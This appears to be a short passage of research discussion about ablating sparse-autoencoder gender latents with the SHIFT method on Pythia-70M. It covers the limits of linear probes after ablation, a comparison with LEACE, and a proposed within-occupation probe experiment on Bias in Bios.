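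After SHIFT's latents are ablated, a linear probe trained on all biographies could probably still predict gender, both because the reconstruction error can contain gender information and because occupation predicts gender. The second reason applies even to a perfect gender latent, so the probe's success alone wouldn't show that the method had failed. Ablation could do better than LEACE when the probe is trained within each occupation, since removing a pure gender latent would leave no gender information for that probe to detect. The experiment would be easy to run because Pythia-70M is small and both its SAEs and a version of Bias in Bios are public.
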